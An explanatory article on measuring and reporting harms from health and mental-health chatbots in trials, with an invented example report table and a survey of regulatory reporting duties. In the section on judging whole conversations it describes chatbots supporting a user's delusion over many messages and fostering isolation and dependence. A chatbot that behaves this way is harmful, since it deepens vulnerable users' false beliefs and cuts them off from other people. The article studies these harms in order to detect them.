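Researchers can count faulty replies, near misses or changes in health. Faulty replies are the easiest to count because they are fairly common and can be studied without patients. In *A comparative cross-sectional evaluation of generative AI chatbots*, researchers asked five public chatbots 61 questions about bacterial vaginosis, a common vaginal condition. All five gave some unsafe or potentially misleading content, but the researchers warn that this does not establish how safe the chatbots are in real use.

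A near miss is a faulty reply that could have harmed someone but did not, perhaps because a pharmacist noticed the wrong dose. Some of the replies that Therabot's staff corrected were probably near misses. European rules for medical device trials already require sponsors to report a fault that might have led to a serious adverse event if nobody had stepped in or circumstances had been less fortunate. Near misses are counted only when someone notices them, so a high count may be a sign of careful monitoring.

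Changes in health matter most, but a study needs a comparison group and a grade of severity to interpret them. In a review of news reports, Hudon recorded the type of outcome separately from its severity, because a psychiatric admission can be moderate or serious harm depending on the circumstances. News reports can't show how common such harm is. Researchers can estimate this in a trial, but readers can't check the estimate if the researchers write only that "no serious problems arose".

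The best approach is to count all three separately and link them. When a participant's health gets worse, researchers should read what the chatbot told that person beforehand. When they find a dangerous reply, they should ask the participant who received it what happened next. No standard tool for this exists yet. Olisaeloka and colleagues found that none of the 21 chatbot studies they reviewed used a standardised or validated instrument to record harms specific to generative AI, such as hallucinations or failed responses to a crisis.

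### Judging the whole conversation

Researchers also have to decide how much of a conversation to judge. Many studies rate single replies or compare questionnaires from the start and end of a trial, and both methods can miss harm that builds up. A chatbot might support someone's delusion for 100 messages and then give a crisis number. Its last reply would look safe, although by then the person may distrust everyone except the chatbot. Another chatbot might make a mistake and correct it in the next message, before the user acts on it. If researchers score only single replies, the second chatbot could score worse.

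A questionnaire at the end of a trial can also miss harm. A caregiver could start a 12-week trial with mild depression, become suicidal in week five, recover with her sister's help and finish with the same score she started with. Many of the harms in the 185 accounts that Morrin and colleagues analysed, such as isolation and broken relationships, tend to develop gradually, so they would not be apparent from any single message.

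To judge the whole course of someone's chatbot use, reviewers would note when the first sign of risk appeared, how many messages passed before the chatbot responded to it, and whether the chatbot kept to that response when the user objected or changed the subject. They would also record how often and at what hours the user chatted, and whether the user mentioned other people less over time. Researchers seldom do anything like this. None of the eight cancer chatbot studies that Jeong and colleagues reviewed assessed how well the chatbot kept track of a conversation, and six described no method for remembering its earlier parts.

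The main practical objection is the time it takes to read the conversations. If a user exchanges 150 pairs of messages with a chatbot, at about 120 words a pair, the record is 18,000 words long and takes about 90 minutes to read. For 120 users, each reviewer would need 180 hours. A random sample of 30 users would take 45 hours, which is feasible for a funded trial. Software could sort the remaining records, as long as reviewers also checked a sample of those it marked as safe.

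Privacy is harder to protect because a caregiver's messages also describe the patient, who may have dementia and be unable to consent. Removing names may not be enough, because relatives could recognise the family from the story. People may also confide less if they know that staff will read everything, and the trial would then underestimate both the benefits and the dangers of private use. CHART calls for researchers to provide all of a chatbot's responses, which is reasonable for scripted questions but could expose real families. In a trial, it would be better for reviewers to read the records on a secure system and publish only their counts, definitions and a few altered examples.

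### What a good report would contain

Suppose researchers test a chatbot for people who care for a relative with dementia. They randomly assign 120 caregivers to the chatbot and 120 to a printed guide for 12 weeks. Every week, both groups answer the same questions about their own health and the patient's. Everything in this table is invented.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Model version | The model's name and dated version, reached through the company's programming interface; no change during the trial |
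| Prompts | Full system prompt and settings in an appendix, with a list of the documents the chatbot could search |
| People excluded | 60 of 300 applicants: 14 with suicidal intent, 6 with psychosis or mania, 40 for reasons unrelated to risk; staff referred the first 20 for care |
| Events defined in advance | Adverse event: any new or worse health problem in the caregiver or patient. Faulty reply: a false statement or omission that could affect care or safety. Missed crisis: a message showing suicidal thoughts that raised no alert |
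| Messages reviewed | Two clinicians read the full records of 30 randomly chosen users (4,500 of 18,000 replies) and every conversation that raised an alert. In the 30 records, they found 36 false statements, which affected 14 users, and 90 omissions, which affected 21 |
| Events in each arm (chatbot, guide) | Caregivers with any adverse event: 46, 44. Depression score up by five points or more: 9, 7. New suicidal thoughts: 4, 3. Patients admitted to hospital: 6, 7. No final questionnaire: 8, 6 |
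| Events linked to replies | One patient's admission followed a false statement about a medicine |
| Escalations and results | 12 alerts, 9 of them false. Staff reached the other 3 caregivers within an hour; 2 saw a doctor that week and 1 declined help. One missed crisis came to light in the weekly questions, and staff phoned the next day |

A report should give both the share of replies that contain false statements and the share of users who receive them, because a company or a critic could truthfully quote only the figure that suits them. Here, 14 of the 30 users, or 47%, received at least one false statement. If each of the 36 false statements was in a different reply, 0.8% of the replies contained one.

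The report also has to include what happens to the patients, who never used the chatbot. Fewer of them were admitted to hospital in the chatbot group than in the other group, so the totals don't show a problem. Researchers would have to read the earlier messages to discover that one admission followed bad advice about a medicine. They still could not be sure that the advice caused it, but they could correct the chatbot before anyone else asked the same question.

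Depression worsened in 9 chatbot users and 7 people with the guide. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in rates runs from about 5 percentage points lower with the chatbot to 8 points higher, so this trial could not rule out a meaningful increase. The report should give that range instead of concluding that the two groups were equally safe.

The software caught three of the four caregivers who had suicidal thoughts. The researchers know about the fourth only because they asked everyone each week. Without those questions, they would have reported that staff reached every person in crisis.

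### What the law requires

Most binding rules concern reports to an authority, and the public may never see those reports. In federally funded US research, for instance, investigators must promptly tell an ethics board about unanticipated problems that put participants at risk. The rule doesn't require them to describe each problem in the published paper.

Once a chatbot is on sale, its maker's duties depend largely on what the maker says it is for. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats software as a medical device if the maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease. Device makers must report deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused or contributed to. An app sold only for general wellness can fall outside these rules, even if many of its users are ill.

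The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a group of outside experts, has also considered generative AI for mental health. According to Olisaeloka and colleagues, the committee stressed the need for safety monitoring after a product goes on sale, definitions of adverse events specific to AI, and a way to pass users in crisis to a human. These recommendations address many of the gaps in the checklists, but they do not bind the FDA or any company.

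The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency also regulates products according to their intended purpose, and makers of medical devices must report serious incidents to it. Its guidance on digital mental health products includes standards for reporting adverse events, though Olisaeloka and colleagues think these need adapting for AI that interacts with users on its own. Guidance from the World Health Organization and the UK government is also advisory. Olisaeloka and colleagues say it agrees on some minimum expectations: a chatbot should detect signs of suicidal thinking or psychosis, match its response to the level of risk, avoid encouraging dependence, and pass people at high risk to human or emergency help.

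The device rules mostly do not apply to general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, as long as their makers do not market them for diagnosis or treatment. However, the European Union's AI Act requires the developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, which include deaths and serious harm to health. This duty applies when the AI directly or indirectly led to the harm, which is hard to establish in cases of psychosis or suicide.

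Some US states have passed laws about companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over time. New York requires their operators to have a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, also requires operators to report to the state each year, starting in July 2027, how many times they referred users to a crisis service. The law excludes chatbots used only for customer service or productivity, but it does not make clear whether a general-purpose chatbot counts as a companion.

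California's referral figure will be easy to misread. A chatbot that recognised no crises would have zero referrals, which might suggest that its users were never in danger, while one that gave out a helpline number at any hint of sadness would have a great many. To interpret the figure, the state would also need to know how many crises each chatbot missed and how many of its referrals were false alarms.
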